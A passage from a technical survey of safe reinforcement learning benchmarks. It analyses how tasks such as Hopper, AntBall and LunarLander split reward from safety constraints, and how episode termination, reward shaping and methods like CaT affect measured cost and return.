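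Basing the limit on the robot's best unconstrained speed is a strange way to choose a safe speed, though. Suppose Hopper's best unconstrained speed is 1.5 metres per second and the limit is half of that, 0.75. If a better training method then gets the robot to 3 metres per second, the same rule would raise the limit to 1.5, even though a robot moving twice as fast has four times the kinetic energy in a collision. A real speed limit would depend on what the robot might hit. The velocity tasks are a reasonable test of whether an algorithm can obey a limit, but the limit is not based on what speed would be safe.

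CRAX supports Hopper and Ant in its velocity tasks, but Tomilin and colleagues used the humanoid for their main evaluation of algorithms. CRAX also supports Hopper in Pathway, where falling adds a separate cost at the end of the episode. This treats falling as a safety cost rather than part of the task reward, as Thomas and colleagues did. But because CRAX merges a task's costs, someone has to decide how many steps into a hazard zone should count the same as one fall.

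### A higher torso and a ball on a plate

Jang and colleagues combined the two approaches in HopperHigh and AntBall. They removed every reward term except forward speed and added a constraint that the standard task does not have. In their view, dropping terms such as control costs and survival bonuses separates the roles of reward and constraint and makes algorithms easier to compare.

In HopperHigh, the robot has to keep its torso at a height of at least 0.85. The reward on each step is

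$$r = \min(v_x,\ 1)$$

so it rises with speed up to 1 and then stays there. An episode lasts at most 400 steps, which makes 400 the highest possible return.

The height requirement is stricter than the standard minimum of 0.7, so it rules out deep crouches as well as falls. But it comes without the standard 11-degree limit on tilt, so a Hopper may lean further as long as its torso stays high enough. The constraint seems closer to what a person would want from a robot that has to keep its body off the ground, and it is easier to explain.

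AntBall gives Ant something to carry. A square plate is fixed to the top of its torso, and the simulator places a ball on the plate at a random position, up to 0.4 from the centre in each direction. Ant can sense where the ball is relative to its torso. The ball's height must stay at or above 1, which the robot violates if it drops the ball. The reward is

$$r = \min(2v_x,\ 1)$$

and episodes again last at most 400 steps.

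Requiring Ant to carry a ball without dropping it creates a constraint with an obvious meaning. Some movements that work well for running tip the ball off, so staying upright is no longer enough. As with the vases in Safety Gym, the constraint concerns an object rather than the robot's own posture, but Ant carries the ball and has to keep it safe for the entire episode.

Dropping the control cost matters far more for Ant than for Hopper, because the term is worth up to 4 per step in Ant and at most 0.003 in Hopper. Thomas and colleagues replaced the alive bonus with a constraint on falling, but neither the reward nor the constraint in AntBall discourages the robot from wasting energy, except where violent movement might upset the ball. A designer who cares about energy or motor wear would have to add a second cost with its own limit.

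The cap on the reward brings back some of the mixing of safety and reward that Jang and colleagues set out to remove. They introduced such caps to stop the estimated value of a policy from exploding at high speeds, but a cap also acts as a mild speed limit because it removes the incentive to go any faster. AntBall's reward stops rising at a speed of 0.5, so an Ant that walks steadily at 0.5 with the ball on its back earns 400, the same as one that sprints and drops it.

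It also means that a sufficiently skilled robot in HopperHigh or AntBall could earn the highest possible return without ever violating the constraint. In the velocity tasks, going faster always earns more reward, so obeying the limit always lowers the return. An unconstrained agent may still drop the ball, because its reward doesn't penalize doing so. These tasks are therefore good for testing whether an algorithm can find safe behaviour among many equally rewarding options, but less useful for studying how much reward an agent has to give up for safety.

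Jang and colleagues compared EigenSafe on these tasks with SAC, an unconstrained algorithm, and two other safe learning methods, RESPO and EFPPO. They trained each with four seeds. For every test episode, they recorded how many steps the robot lasted before its first violation, up to 400, and how much reward it collected over the whole episode, regardless of violations. This keeps the two measures separate. A robot that drops the ball at step 10 and keeps running gets a high return and a very poor safety score, whereas in the standard tasks an early fall would lower the return.

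EigenSafe had the best balance of the two measures on all four tasks, which also included versions of HalfCheetah and LunarLander. In training, Jang and colleagues set the required survival rate per step to 1, the strictest possible value. In their theory, the penalty coefficient varies with the state and action, but they used a single coefficient and found that it grew large enough to enforce the constraint.

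They attribute the result to EigenSafe's more accurate estimates of safety. That is plausible, but EFPPO was designed for a somewhat different problem, and they had to rescale the reward before it could run on these tasks. All of the methods learned from the simplified rewards, so the experiment compares the algorithms but doesn't show whether the simplified rewards made any of them safer. Testing that would require training the same algorithm twice under the same height or ball constraint, once with the standard reward and once with forward speed alone, and comparing violations and speed.

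### What moved and what stayed

The table summarises how each version divides the old reward. "Mixed" means that part of the reward, or ending the episode, still affects safety.

| Version | What leaves the reward | What enters the constraint | What remains mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper and Ant, Thomas and colleagues | The alive bonus | Falling, defined by the standard healthy range | A fall still ends the episode and cuts off later reward |
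| Hopper and Ant velocity tasks, Ji and colleagues | Apparently nothing | Speed above a limit | The alive bonus, while falls carry no cost |
| HopperHigh, Jang and colleagues | The alive bonus and control cost | Torso height below 0.85 | The cap on rewarded speed |
| AntBall, Jang and colleagues | The alive bonus, control cost and contact cost | Dropping the ball | The cap on rewarded speed |

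## LunarLander: dividing one reward into a task and its safety limits

A designer can remove the alive bonus from Hopper's reward by deleting one term. LunarLander's reward is harder to divide because several of its terms serve both the task and safety. In this two-dimensional simulation, also from Gym, a spacecraft has to land on a flat pad between two flags. The ground elsewhere is uneven and changes with every episode. At each step the agent can fire the main engine or one of two side engines, or do nothing. A second version lets it vary the throttle.

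### The standard reward

Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* page describes the reward in words, and the source code of version 2, *lunar_lander.py*, contains the exact formula. The version history lists no change to the reward in version 3, the current one. Each state has a score

$$\Phi(s) = -100\,d - 100\,v - 100\,|\theta| + 10\,\ell$$

where *d* is the distance from the pad, *v* is the speed, θ is the tilt in radians and ℓ is the number of legs touching the ground. The reward for a step is the change in this score minus a charge for the engines:

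$$r = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s) - 0.3\,m - 0.03\,k$$

Here *m* and *k* are the throttles of the main and side engines, from 0 (off) to 1 (full power). On the last step, the reward is instead −100 if the craft's body hits the ground or the craft drifts out of the frame sideways, and +100 if the craft comes to rest.

Distances and speeds are in rescaled units. The pad extends 0.2 to either side of the centre, and the frame extends 1. A speed of 1 is 7.5 simulator units per second vertically and 5 horizontally, so the formula gives horizontal motion a value 1.5 times that of vertical motion at the same simulator speed.

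Two hypothetical flights begin at the standard height, directly above the pad, with a downward speed of 0.5. One craft brakes and settles on the pad. The other never fires its engines and hits the ground at a speed of about 1.9.

| Part of the score | At the start | End of the landing | Just before the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | −141 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed | −50 | 0 | −190 |
| Tilt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
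| Legs | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Total, Φ | −191 | 20 | −190 |

The landing gains 211 from the change in score, loses about 30 in engine penalties and gains 100 at the end, for a return of about 281. The figure of 30 comes from a comment in the source code and assumes a competent landing. The crash gains 1 from the change in score, has no fuel penalty and loses 100 at the end, for a return of about −99.

Gymnasium counts an episode as a solution if it scores at least 200. The reward for coming to rest doesn't depend on where the craft is, so a gentle landing at a distance of 0.5, well off the pad, would lose only 50 points and still count as a solution.

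### Shaping and the best policy

Reward shaping means adding reward to guide learning. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state a score Φ, called its potential, and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step. Over an episode of *T* steps, nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

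If the potential of every final state is zero, only −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>) remains, and the agent cannot change its starting state. Every policy gains the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of added reward for transitions between states has this guarantee, apart from trivial rescaling, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates. The added reward speeds up learning because an agent that brakes is rewarded at once instead of waiting for the landing.

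LunarLander's shaping resembles this but differs in two ways, the more important being that its potential is not zero at the end. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a nonzero potential in the final state biases the return and can change which policy is best. In LunarLander, the undiscounted return is the score just before the end minus the score at the start, minus fuel penalties, plus or minus 100, so the shaping in effect grades how the flight ends.

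The landing returns 380 points more than the crash. If shaping's final potential were zero, as the theory requires, the landing would return 261 and the crash 91, a gap of 170. The nonzero final potential adds the other 210 points. It also gives the craft a reason to land on the pad. The craft receives 100 points for coming to rest anywhere, so with a final potential of zero it would have no lasting reason to prefer the pad to any other spot where it could land.

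The other difference is the missing γ, which leaves an extra reward of (1 − γ)Φ on every step when an algorithm discounts rewards. At γ = 0.99, a speed of 1 reduces the reward by 1 point per step. This penalty does little to slow a descent, because a craft falling twice as fast loses twice as many points per step but takes half as many steps.

The crash penalty, by contrast, changes the best policy even when the shaping is perfect. Suppose a careful pilot lands 99% of the time and loses 45 points for fuel use, while a hasty one lands 85% of the time and loses 25. If landing earns 100 points and crashing has no penalty, the careful pilot averages 54 points and the hasty one 60. A 100-point penalty for crashing changes the averages to 53 and 45, which makes the careful policy the better one. A designer who wants to move safety out of the reward should therefore remove this penalty first.

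### Task, safety or fuel

| Term | What it mostly expresses |
|---|---|
| Distance | The task |
| Speed and tilt | Guidance in flight, safety at touchdown |
| Leg contact | The task |
| Engine charges | Resource use |
| +100 for coming to rest | The task |
| −100 for a crash | Safety |
| −100 for leaving the frame | Failure at the task, or safety if the craft must stay in a cleared area |

The speed term is hard to classify as task or safety because its effect changes during the flight. At touchdown, it is a fair measure of how badly the impact would damage the craft. Earlier, it hardly restrains the agent, because slowing down restores the reward lost by speeding up. Diving and braking late can also save fuel, because the engine spends less time holding the craft up against gravity.

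In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) trained an agent on the standard reward until it averaged over 200 points, and noted that it often relied on high speeds. They then kept the full reward and required the speed to stay below 0.9 at every step, aiming for no violations in 95% of episodes. They tested each method in ten training runs, with 200 evaluation episodes.

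| Method | Episodes with no speeding |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Limit on cumulative cost | 89.0% |
| Limit on the chance of any violation, simpler algorithm | 93.3% |
| Limit on the chance of any violation, improved algorithm | 95.3% |

All three constrained methods had lower average returns than the unconstrained one, although the improved algorithm came close. In the first row, the reward weighted speed heavily, yet about one flight in six still exceeded the limit. The shaping term therefore cannot replace a constraint for a designer who cares about speed throughout the flight.

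Fuel is hard to classify for a different reason. In LunarLander it never runs out, so wasting it only loses points. In a real craft with a fixed tank, running out before touchdown could be fatal. Fuel use would then fit a cumulative cost, with the tank's capacity as the limit. The 30 points that a competent landing loses for fuel would correspond to 100 steps of the main engine at full power. But the limit would have to hold in every episode, not just on average, because a craft that runs out can't use fuel saved on another flight.

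If saving fuel matters beyond staying within a limit, some of the fuel penalty belongs in the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Planetary Powered Descent and Landing*, from 2018, uses this approach with a more realistic simulated lander. Its reward balances fuel use against how closely the craft follows a target speed for each position, and adds a bonus for landing within set limits on position, speed and orientation. Rewarding saved fuel can also backfire. According to the project page *lunar lander continuous*, an agent that earns points for leftover fuel however the flight ends may immediately veer out of bounds with its tank nearly full.

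### LunarLanderHard

Jang and colleagues took speed and tilt out of the reward when they built LunarLanderHard to test EigenSafe. They describe its reward in their main text as given only for reaching the goal, but the full definition in their appendix contains more:

$$r = \begin{cases} 30 & \text{after a successful landing} \\ -10 & \text{outside the frame} \\ 100\,(d^- - d) - 0.3\,m - 0.03\,k & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

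where *d*<sup>−</sup> is the distance from the target one step earlier. The shaping for distance remains, and so do the engine charges at their standard rates. This is a different choice from the one they made for HopperHigh and AntBall, where they dropped the charges for effort. The terms for speed, tilt and leg contact have gone, along with the payment for crashing.

In their place is a safe set with three conditions:

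- The speed is at most 0.5.
- The tilt is at most 45 degrees in either direction.
- The horizontal position is between 6 and 14.

The main text describes the first constraint as a limit on landing velocity, but the definition applies it at every step, so a craft that descends too fast violates it even if it slows down before landing. The position is in simulator units, where the frame runs from 0 to 20 and the pad from 8 to 12. The speed must be in LunarLander's rescaled units if the simulator's clock is unchanged. At 0.5 simulator units per second, a craft could descend only 4 units in the 400 steps of an episode, so it could not land, because it starts at least 6 units above its landing height.

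LunarLanderHard also varies the starting position. The standard craft always begins at the top centre and gets a random push. In the hard version, the simulator places it anywhere between 8.5 and 11.5 horizontally and between 10 and 11 vertically. This is lower than the standard height of about 13.3, so there is less room to brake.

With the crash penalty removed, the constraint is nearly the only thing that discourages a crash. A craft that falls straight onto the pad receives almost the same reward for approaching the target as one that lands gently from the same starting point. The gentle landing earns another 30 points, but the fuel penalty cancels this bonus if the craft uses as much fuel as a competent landing in the standard task. In that case, the two flights have similar returns under Jang and colleagues' reward, whereas they differ by 380 points under the standard reward. The speed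 limit distinguishes them, because a craft that falls from rest with its engines off exceeds the limit of 0.5 after about 19 steps.

### What the plots show

Jang and colleagues compared EigenSafe with SAC, RESPO and EFPPO on the same two measures as for HopperHigh and AntBall, plotting steps before the first violation on the horizontal axis and total reward on the vertical. RESPO learns to predict future violations and uses Lagrange multipliers to avoid them, while EFPPO searches over a cost budget without multipliers. EigenSafe is again in the upper right of the plot, where both measures are high.

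The plot supports the claim that, in this version of the task and with these settings, EigenSafe balanced the two measures better on average than the other methods. It is weaker evidence of how often a craft would land safely. Jang and colleagues ran five test episodes at each of the last three evaluations for each of four training seeds, or 60 episodes per method. Even if none of the 60 had contained a violation, the true failure rate could still be nearly 5%, and the episodes come from only four training runs.

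The bars around each average run from the lowest value to the highest, so they show the worst flight but not how common bad flights were. An average of 300 steps could mean that every craft failed at step 300, or that three quarters lasted all 400 steps and the rest failed immediately. A standard episode also ends when the craft lands, and Jang and colleagues don't explain whether a safe landing after 150 steps counts as 150 or as the full 400.

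A crash on the pad can earn about as much total reward as a landing, so a plot of total reward cannot replace a count of successful landings. Separate counts of speed, tilt and position violations would also help, because a craft that drifts slightly too far sideways and one that plummets each count as one failure.

### Other ways to divide the reward

MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version for multi-objective learning, returns four numbers at each step: the reward for landing (+100) or crashing (−100), the shaping reward, the main engine's fuel use and the side engines' fuel use. Fuel is therefore easy to limit or weigh separately, but task and safety are still mixed because the shaping reward combines speed and tilt with distance, and landing and crashing share a signal. An agent that lands in 75% of episodes and crashes in 25% averages 50 on that signal, and so does one that lands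 in 60%, crashes in 10% and runs out of time in the rest. To find the crash rate, a researcher has to count the −100 rewards in the individual steps.

*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaces all the reward terms. The craft has to reach a rectangular target region without touching the ground or the edges of the frame, and its safety margin is its distance from the nearest of these. This is the cleanest split of the group, but the target and the margin depend only on position, so a craft succeeds even if it enters the target region at full speed. This makes the problem closer to navigation than to landing.

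In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020), a teacher program intervenes when the craft is in danger and resets it to another state. The agent earns 100 for a successful landing, with potential-based shaping for distance and leg contact, and loses 100 if it runs out of time. Landing on the pad also becomes a safety matter, because the craft can't sense its height above the uneven ground and can guarantee a safe landing only on the pad. The same reasoning supports a limit on horizontal position, though LunarLanderHard's limit extends 2 units past each edge of the pad and so permits some landings on rough ground.

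| Version | Speed | Fuel | Crashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | In the reward and under a limit | In the reward | In the reward |
| LunarLanderHard | Under a limit | In the reward | Covered by the limits on speed and tilt |
| MO-Gymnasium | In the shaping signal | Two signals of its own | In one signal with landing |
| Reach-avoid version | No restriction | Not counted | In the safety margin |

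### Guidance that the learner loses

A speed limit of 0.5 is easier to discuss than a weight of 100 on the change in speed. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports that engineers working with legged robots found controllers easier to interpret and tune when they used explicit limits in physical units instead of equivalent reward terms. It also warns that the usual methods must learn a separate estimate of future cost for each constraint, and that training becomes less stable as constraints are added.

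The learner also loses useful feedback. In the standard task, cutting the speed by 0.1 immediately earns 10 points, far more than the 0.3 deducted for a step of the main engine. In LunarLanderHard, braking earns nothing. It uses fuel and slows the approach to the pad, which is now the main source of reward. The reward therefore favours speeding up towards the limit, and only the constraint discourages it. An indicator cost would stay at zero until the craft was already too fast. EigenSafe's learned safety score can fall before a violation and so restore some of this feedback, but it first has to learn from failures.

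Constraints can guide the agent directly if the designer knows what a good pilot would do. *Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses constraints based on vertical speed and tilt to steer the agent towards the right engine, such as a side engine when the craft leans over. After 500 episodes, the average return was just below the 200 needed to solve the task. But the designer has to choose the states where these constraints apply, and the number required grows quickly in larger problems.

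The designer could also keep speed and tilt in the shaping, multiplying the next state's potential by γ and setting the final potential to zero, while limiting speed and tilt separately. This shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and doesn't change the costs, so the best feasible policy stays the same. The designer would then report the return without the shaping and would have to reward landing on the pad explicitly.

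Müller and Kudenko identify a practical drawback of this. When the potential jumps to zero at the end, the last step can carry a large shaping reward. A craft about to crash with a score of −190 would receive a shaping reward of 190 on impact, which outweighs a crash penalty of −100. The rewards still add up correctly over the whole episode, but early in training the agent may learn to end episodes in any way it can. Adding a constant to the potential can reverse the sign of that last reward, but then the agent may learn to avoid every ending, including a landing. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) allows non-zero final potentials to speed up learning, but gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

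## What ending the episode at a violation does to the separation

Ending an episode can change what an agent learns, even without reward shaping, because the agent earns no further reward in that episode. A rule that ends the episode at a violation therefore works as a penalty, even if the designer has removed every safety term from the reward.

Take a Hopper that earns a steady 1.74 per step, 0.74 for speed and 1 for the alive bonus. If a fall ends the episode, the discounted loss at γ = 0.99 is

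$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t \times 1.74 = \frac{1.74}{1-0.99} = 174$$

Removing the alive bonus reduces this loss to 74. The plain MBPO agent, which Thomas and colleagues trained with neither a bonus nor an explicit penalty, therefore still lost reward when it fell.

This hidden penalty depends on how much reward the robot is earning, not on how harmful the fall is. Without the bonus, a Hopper that earns 0.05 per step loses 5 by falling, and one that earns 2 per step loses 200. The deterrent is therefore weakest early in training, when falls are most common.

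If steps earn negative reward, an agent benefits from ending the episode early. Tomilin and colleagues found that an untrained Ant in Safety-Gymnasium had a return of about −175 because its oversized motor commands incurred a large control penalty. If falling ends the episode, such an agent can raise its return by falling sooner.

A Lagrangian method can create the same problem when the task reward is positive. If a speeding Hopper earns 2.5 per step and the penalty coefficient has risen to 3, each speeding step is worth −0.5. Slowing down would be better, but an agent that hasn't learned to do that can avoid further negative rewards by falling over, which ends the episode.

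### Short episodes look safe

In a velocity task, where each speeding step costs 1, an episode shorter than 25 steps cannot exceed the usual limit of 25. More generally, a robot that speeds on a fraction ρ of its steps and falls after *T* steps has a cost of ρ*T*, so it complies whenever

$$T \le \frac{25}{\rho}$$

A Hopper that exceeds the speed limit on every step still meets the cost limit if it falls within 25 steps. If it exceeds the speed limit on only a tenth of its steps, it can fall as late as step 250 and still meet the cost limit.

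*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) documents this effect in Safety-Gymnasium's Hopper velocity task. During the first third of training, the Lagrangian algorithm TRPO-Lag had a lower average cost than another safe-learning algorithm, SAC-LB, but its episodes were much shorter. SAC-LB explored more safely by the paper's own measure, which divides the longest run of unsafe steps by the length of the episode.

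Dividing the number of violations by episode length keeps an early fall from making a speeding agent look safer, but the fall itself still doesn't count as a violation. A Hopper that never speeds but falls after 30 steps gets a perfect safety score.

### Pathway

When the two-legged walker in CRAX's Pathway task falls, meaning its torso leaves the healthy range, the episode ends and the walker incurs a terminal cost, which adds to its cumulative cost. It also loses the alive bonus and the later reward for speed, but avoids every hazard on the rest of the path.

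This last effect can outweigh the terminal cost. On the hardest level, unconstrained PPO had an average cost of 36.7. Suppose a walker builds up cost at a steady rate that would reach 36.7 over a full episode of 2,000 steps. If it falls halfway through, its hazard cost is only about 18.4, so the episode stays within the limit of 25 as long as the terminal cost is below about 6.6.

A larger terminal cost prevents this and can give the limit a clear meaning. If each fall adds a cost of 500, a limit of 25 allows falls in at most 5% of episodes, even if the walker avoids every hazard. But hazards count toward the same limit, so a walker that never falls could reach a cost of 25 by stepping into hazards.

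The published results suggest that early falls may matter in practice. The table shows PPO and two constrained algorithms, FOCOPS and CRPO.

| Algorithm | Level 1 reward | Level 1 cost | Level 2 reward | Level 2 cost | Level 3 reward | Level 3 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 8,262 | 15.0 | 10,434 | 21.8 | 11,025 | 36.7 |
| FOCOPS | 877 | 6.2 | 856 | 6.8 | 769 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 1,147 | 7.3 | 785 | 7.0 | 628 | 7.3 |

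As the largest gap between hazards shrinks from 6 metres on level 1 to 2 metres on level 3, PPO's cost more than doubles, while the costs of FOCOPS and CRPO hardly change. We would expect this if the FOCOPS and CRPO walkers fell near the start and most of their cost was the fixed cost of falling. If the alive bonus is the usual 1 per step, with no rescaling, staying upright for 2,000 steps would also have produced more reward than either algorithm received.

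Tomilin and colleagues say FOCOPS barely learns on this task but don't report falls. Other explanations are possible, such as a different bonus and walkers that hardly move. Both algorithms count as safe on all three levels under the benchmark's rule.

### Using termination to enforce the limit

Some researchers deliberately end episodes to make agents obey constraints. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to turn a constrained problem into an ordinary one. The simulator keeps a running total of cost, and the agent receives its normal reward while the total is within the limit. Once the total exceeds the limit, the agent receives a termination reward $r_e$ and moves to an absorbing state, which it can never leave.

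They prove that the best policy in this new problem also solves the constrained one if $r_e$ is low enough. A policy that obeys the limit has the same return in both problems, while one that breaks it gets the reward it collected before the violation plus $r_e$. If the best compliant policy has a return of 12 and another policy can collect 15 before the cutoff, any $r_e$ below −3 makes the compliant policy better. $r_e$ still has to be chosen with some care, because in their experiments lower values made the agents more cautious, which reduced both cost and reward.

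The proof assumes a deterministic environment. It applies the limit to each episode, so the new problem is stricter than one that limits average cost. For example, the new problem would rule out Point's mixture of shortcut and detour, because every episode on the shortcut has a cost of 60.

Ending episodes early can also speed up learning, because the agent doesn't have to explore unsafe states. For finite deterministic problems where unsafe states can't be left, Sun and colleagues compare the reward that agents lose while learning. In the worst case, an agent without early termination loses at least

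$$\frac{|S|}{|S|-|S_c|+1}$$

times as much as a suitable agent with it, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|S_c|$ the number of unsafe ones. With 100 states, 40 of them unsafe, the ratio is about 1.6.

In a maze with lava, Sun and colleagues' method succeeded in 10 out of 10 attempts on an easy layout and 8 out of 10 on a hard one. CPO succeeded in 4 and 0, and PPO-Lag in 3 and 1. On Safety Gym's Goal tasks, Sun and colleagues ended the episode at the first cost of any kind, although the official limits were 25 for Point and 50 for Car. With Car, this gave lower cost and higher reward than letting the agent track how much of its cost limit remained.

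These results don't isolate the effect of termination. Agents whose episodes constantly end early see few states, so Sun and colleagues added a recurrent network that summarises recent steps. Their algorithm also did better with the network than without it on 13 of 16 ordinary control tasks, so the network probably accounts for some of the advantage.

Sun and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, three robots that had to run without falling. They removed the alive bonus during training and ran both their algorithm and its plain version with and without early termination. Both versions learned to move with termination and failed without it. Termination can evidently provide much of the alive bonus's benefit, though some of the improvement may come from not spending training time on fallen robots.

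Ending the episode at the first cost fails when the task requires some cost. Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts inside a closed ring of unsafe ground with a cost limit of 1. It may cross the ring once, but if the crossing ends the episode, it never learns what to do outside.

The cutoff can also distort the reported cost. *OmniSafe* (2023), a library of safe-learning algorithms, includes some that stop an episode when its cost reaches the limit of 25, and several of their published average costs are exactly 25.00. Since no episode can go past 25, practically every episode must have reached the cutoff. The policies might have reached costs in the hundreds if the episodes had continued.

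### Termination by degrees

*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) tested immediate termination on a simulated four-legged robot with more than 60 constraint terms. The robot earned no reward, probably because an untrained robot always violates at least one constraint and so never gets any feedback.

Their alternative, Constraints as Terminations (CaT), keeps the simulation running but removes a share δ of all reward from the violation onwards. This has the same effect on expected reward as ending the episode with probability δ. The share is

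$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i \, \min\!\left(1, \frac{e_i}{m_i}\right)$$

where $e_i$ is how far the robot exceeds constraint *i*, $m_i$ is a moving average of the largest recent excess, and $p_i$ is the most that this constraint can remove. Suppose that a joint with a torque limit of 3 newton metres applies 3.5, the largest recent excess is 1, and $p_i$ is 0.25. Then δ is 0.125, and a robot with a steady reward of 1.74 loses about 22 instead of 174.

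Chane-Sane and colleagues set $p_i$ to 1 for collisions of the body or knees and for excessive foot forces. For the other constraints, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) applies CaT to capturing tumbling objects and explains that the lower values let an agent recover from a violation and discover how to satisfy the constraint.

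On flat ground in simulation, the results over four training seeds were:

| Method | Reward | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Early termination at any violation | 0 | Not applicable |
| CaT with every $p_i$ set to 1 | 0 | Not applicable |
| N-P3O, a constrained algorithm | 593 | 8% |
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

N-P3O was the CaT paper's own reproduction of earlier work, so someone else might have tuned it better. CaT also worked on the real robot, which crossed stairs, a slope and a high platform in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. Making the task itself a constraint, by requiring the robot to follow its commanded velocity, raised success to 91% and torque violations to 1.7%.

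CaT is simple to add to an existing algorithm, but it gives up much of the separation between task reward and safety constraints. The designer chooses $p_i$, which sets the penalty for a violation rather than an acceptable frequency of violations. This penalty again rises with the robot's future reward. Because only the largest term counts, a robot that is already violating one constraint badly gets no extra penalty for a milder violation of another.

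The method also requires rewards that are never negative, since shrinking a negative reward would encourage violations. Chane-Sane and colleagues note that a designer can meet this condition by shifting rewards upwards. But this adds a constant to every step's reward, which is the same as an alive bonus, so it would restore any such bonus the designer had removed.

*Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that CaT covers only special cases of constrained reinforcement learning, whose standard form includes a cost budget, but that these cases are enough for most robot control. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* reports that earlier work with CaT did not examine how termination interacts with the reward terms it scales. According to *LoComposition* (2026), researchers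 have since extended CaT to algorithms that reuse stored experience and tested it on simulated humanoids with muscles.

### What should happen after a fall

After a violation, a designer can end the episode, let it continue, or move the robot to an absorbing state. *LOCU* (2026), which trains walking robots under several constraints, uses a version of the absorbing state. When a robot falls, the simulator holds its state and reward fixed until the episode's scheduled end, so early endings don't distort the measured costs.

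Suppose a Hopper in a 1,000-step episode earns a reward of 1.74 per step for 200 steps and then falls. Each step in a fallen state has a cost of 1.

| After the fall | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The episode ends | 348 | 1 |
| The simulation continues and the robot lies still | 348 | 800 |
| The robot enters an absorbing state with a reward of −0.5 per step | −52 | 800 |
| The simulator holds the state and a last reward of 0.74 | 940 | 800 |

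If a fall ends the episode, the Hopper can fall in every episode and still meet a limit of 25. Under the other three rules, it can fall like this in only about 3% of episodes. A designer who wants falls to end episodes should therefore set a separate limit on the share of episodes with a fall.

Continuing the simulation makes sense if the robot can recover, as Point can after crossing a hazard, but it is less useful for a Hopper that can't get up. An absorbing state with a large enough penalty lets the designer control how much a fall reduces the return. The algorithm can apply all the later penalties at once instead of simulating the remaining steps, as in Thomas and colleagues' SMBPO. Holding the reward fixed after a fall is riskier, because a robot that falls at a moment of high reward keeps receiving that reward.

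A benchmark can use different termination rules for training and evaluation. Early termination seems to help robots learn to walk, so there is a good case for using it in training. In evaluation, fixed-length episodes make cumulative costs comparable, and a separate count of falls shows whether a low cost came from careful walking. Jang and colleagues come close to this in their tests of EigenSafe, where they count reward over the whole episode even after a violation.

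## How much reward is lost when the limit is enforced

In theory, the reward lost to a cost limit is the difference between the best return without the limit and the best return within it. Nobody knows either number for a simulated robot, so researchers train an unconstrained algorithm, usually PPO, and compare its return with those of constrained algorithms on the same task. The difference they measure also includes reward that a constrained algorithm missed for other reasons, such as never learning to walk.

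### Safety Gym in 2019

Ray and colleagues reported each algorithm's results as a fraction of PPO's, averaged over 18 environments with three seeds each. For cost, they compared only the excess over the limit of 25. If PPO had a cost of 125 and another algorithm had 35, the other algorithm's result would be 10/100, or 0.1.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Return with Point | Return with Car | Return with Doggo |
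|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO, also unconstrained | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.436 | 1.158 | 0.688 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.348 | 0.373 | 0.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.565 | 0.374 | 0.054 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 1.005 | 0.794 | 0.552 |

PPO-Lagrangian removed 97% of the excess cost and lost 76% of the return. CPO lost far less return but removed only 41% of the excess cost, which means that much of its return came from policies that violate the limit.

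The average combines very different results for different robots. Without constraints, PPO could make the four-legged Doggo run, but both Lagrangian methods earned almost no reward with it. They failed to learn walking and safety together, so their results are weak evidence of how much reward Doggo must lose to be safe. Excluding Doggo raises TRPO-Lagrangian's average return from 0.33 to 0.47.

More hazards also made the loss larger. PPO-Lagrangian's return was 35% of PPO's on level 1 and 13% on level 2. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and cautioned that their results don't show the best each algorithm can do.

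### Twenty-four problems in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and seven cost-aware algorithms on all eight CRAX tasks at all three levels. They used ten seeds and 500 million steps per run. They call a policy safe if its average cost is below 25. The table counts results over the 24 combinations of task and level.

| Algorithm | What it does with cost | Safe | Highest safe reward | Worst average cost |
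|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 | 1,245 |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent how much of the limit is left | 6 | 1 | 481 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from reward | 12 | 1 | 418 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 3 | 36.3 |
| P3O | Penalises the excess over the limit | 17 | 8 | 29.0 |
| PPOPID | Lagrangian method with steadier updates | 19 | 1 | 26.5 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each policy update | 20 | 6 | 32.5 |
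| PPOLag | Lagrangian method | 23 | 2 | 25.3 |

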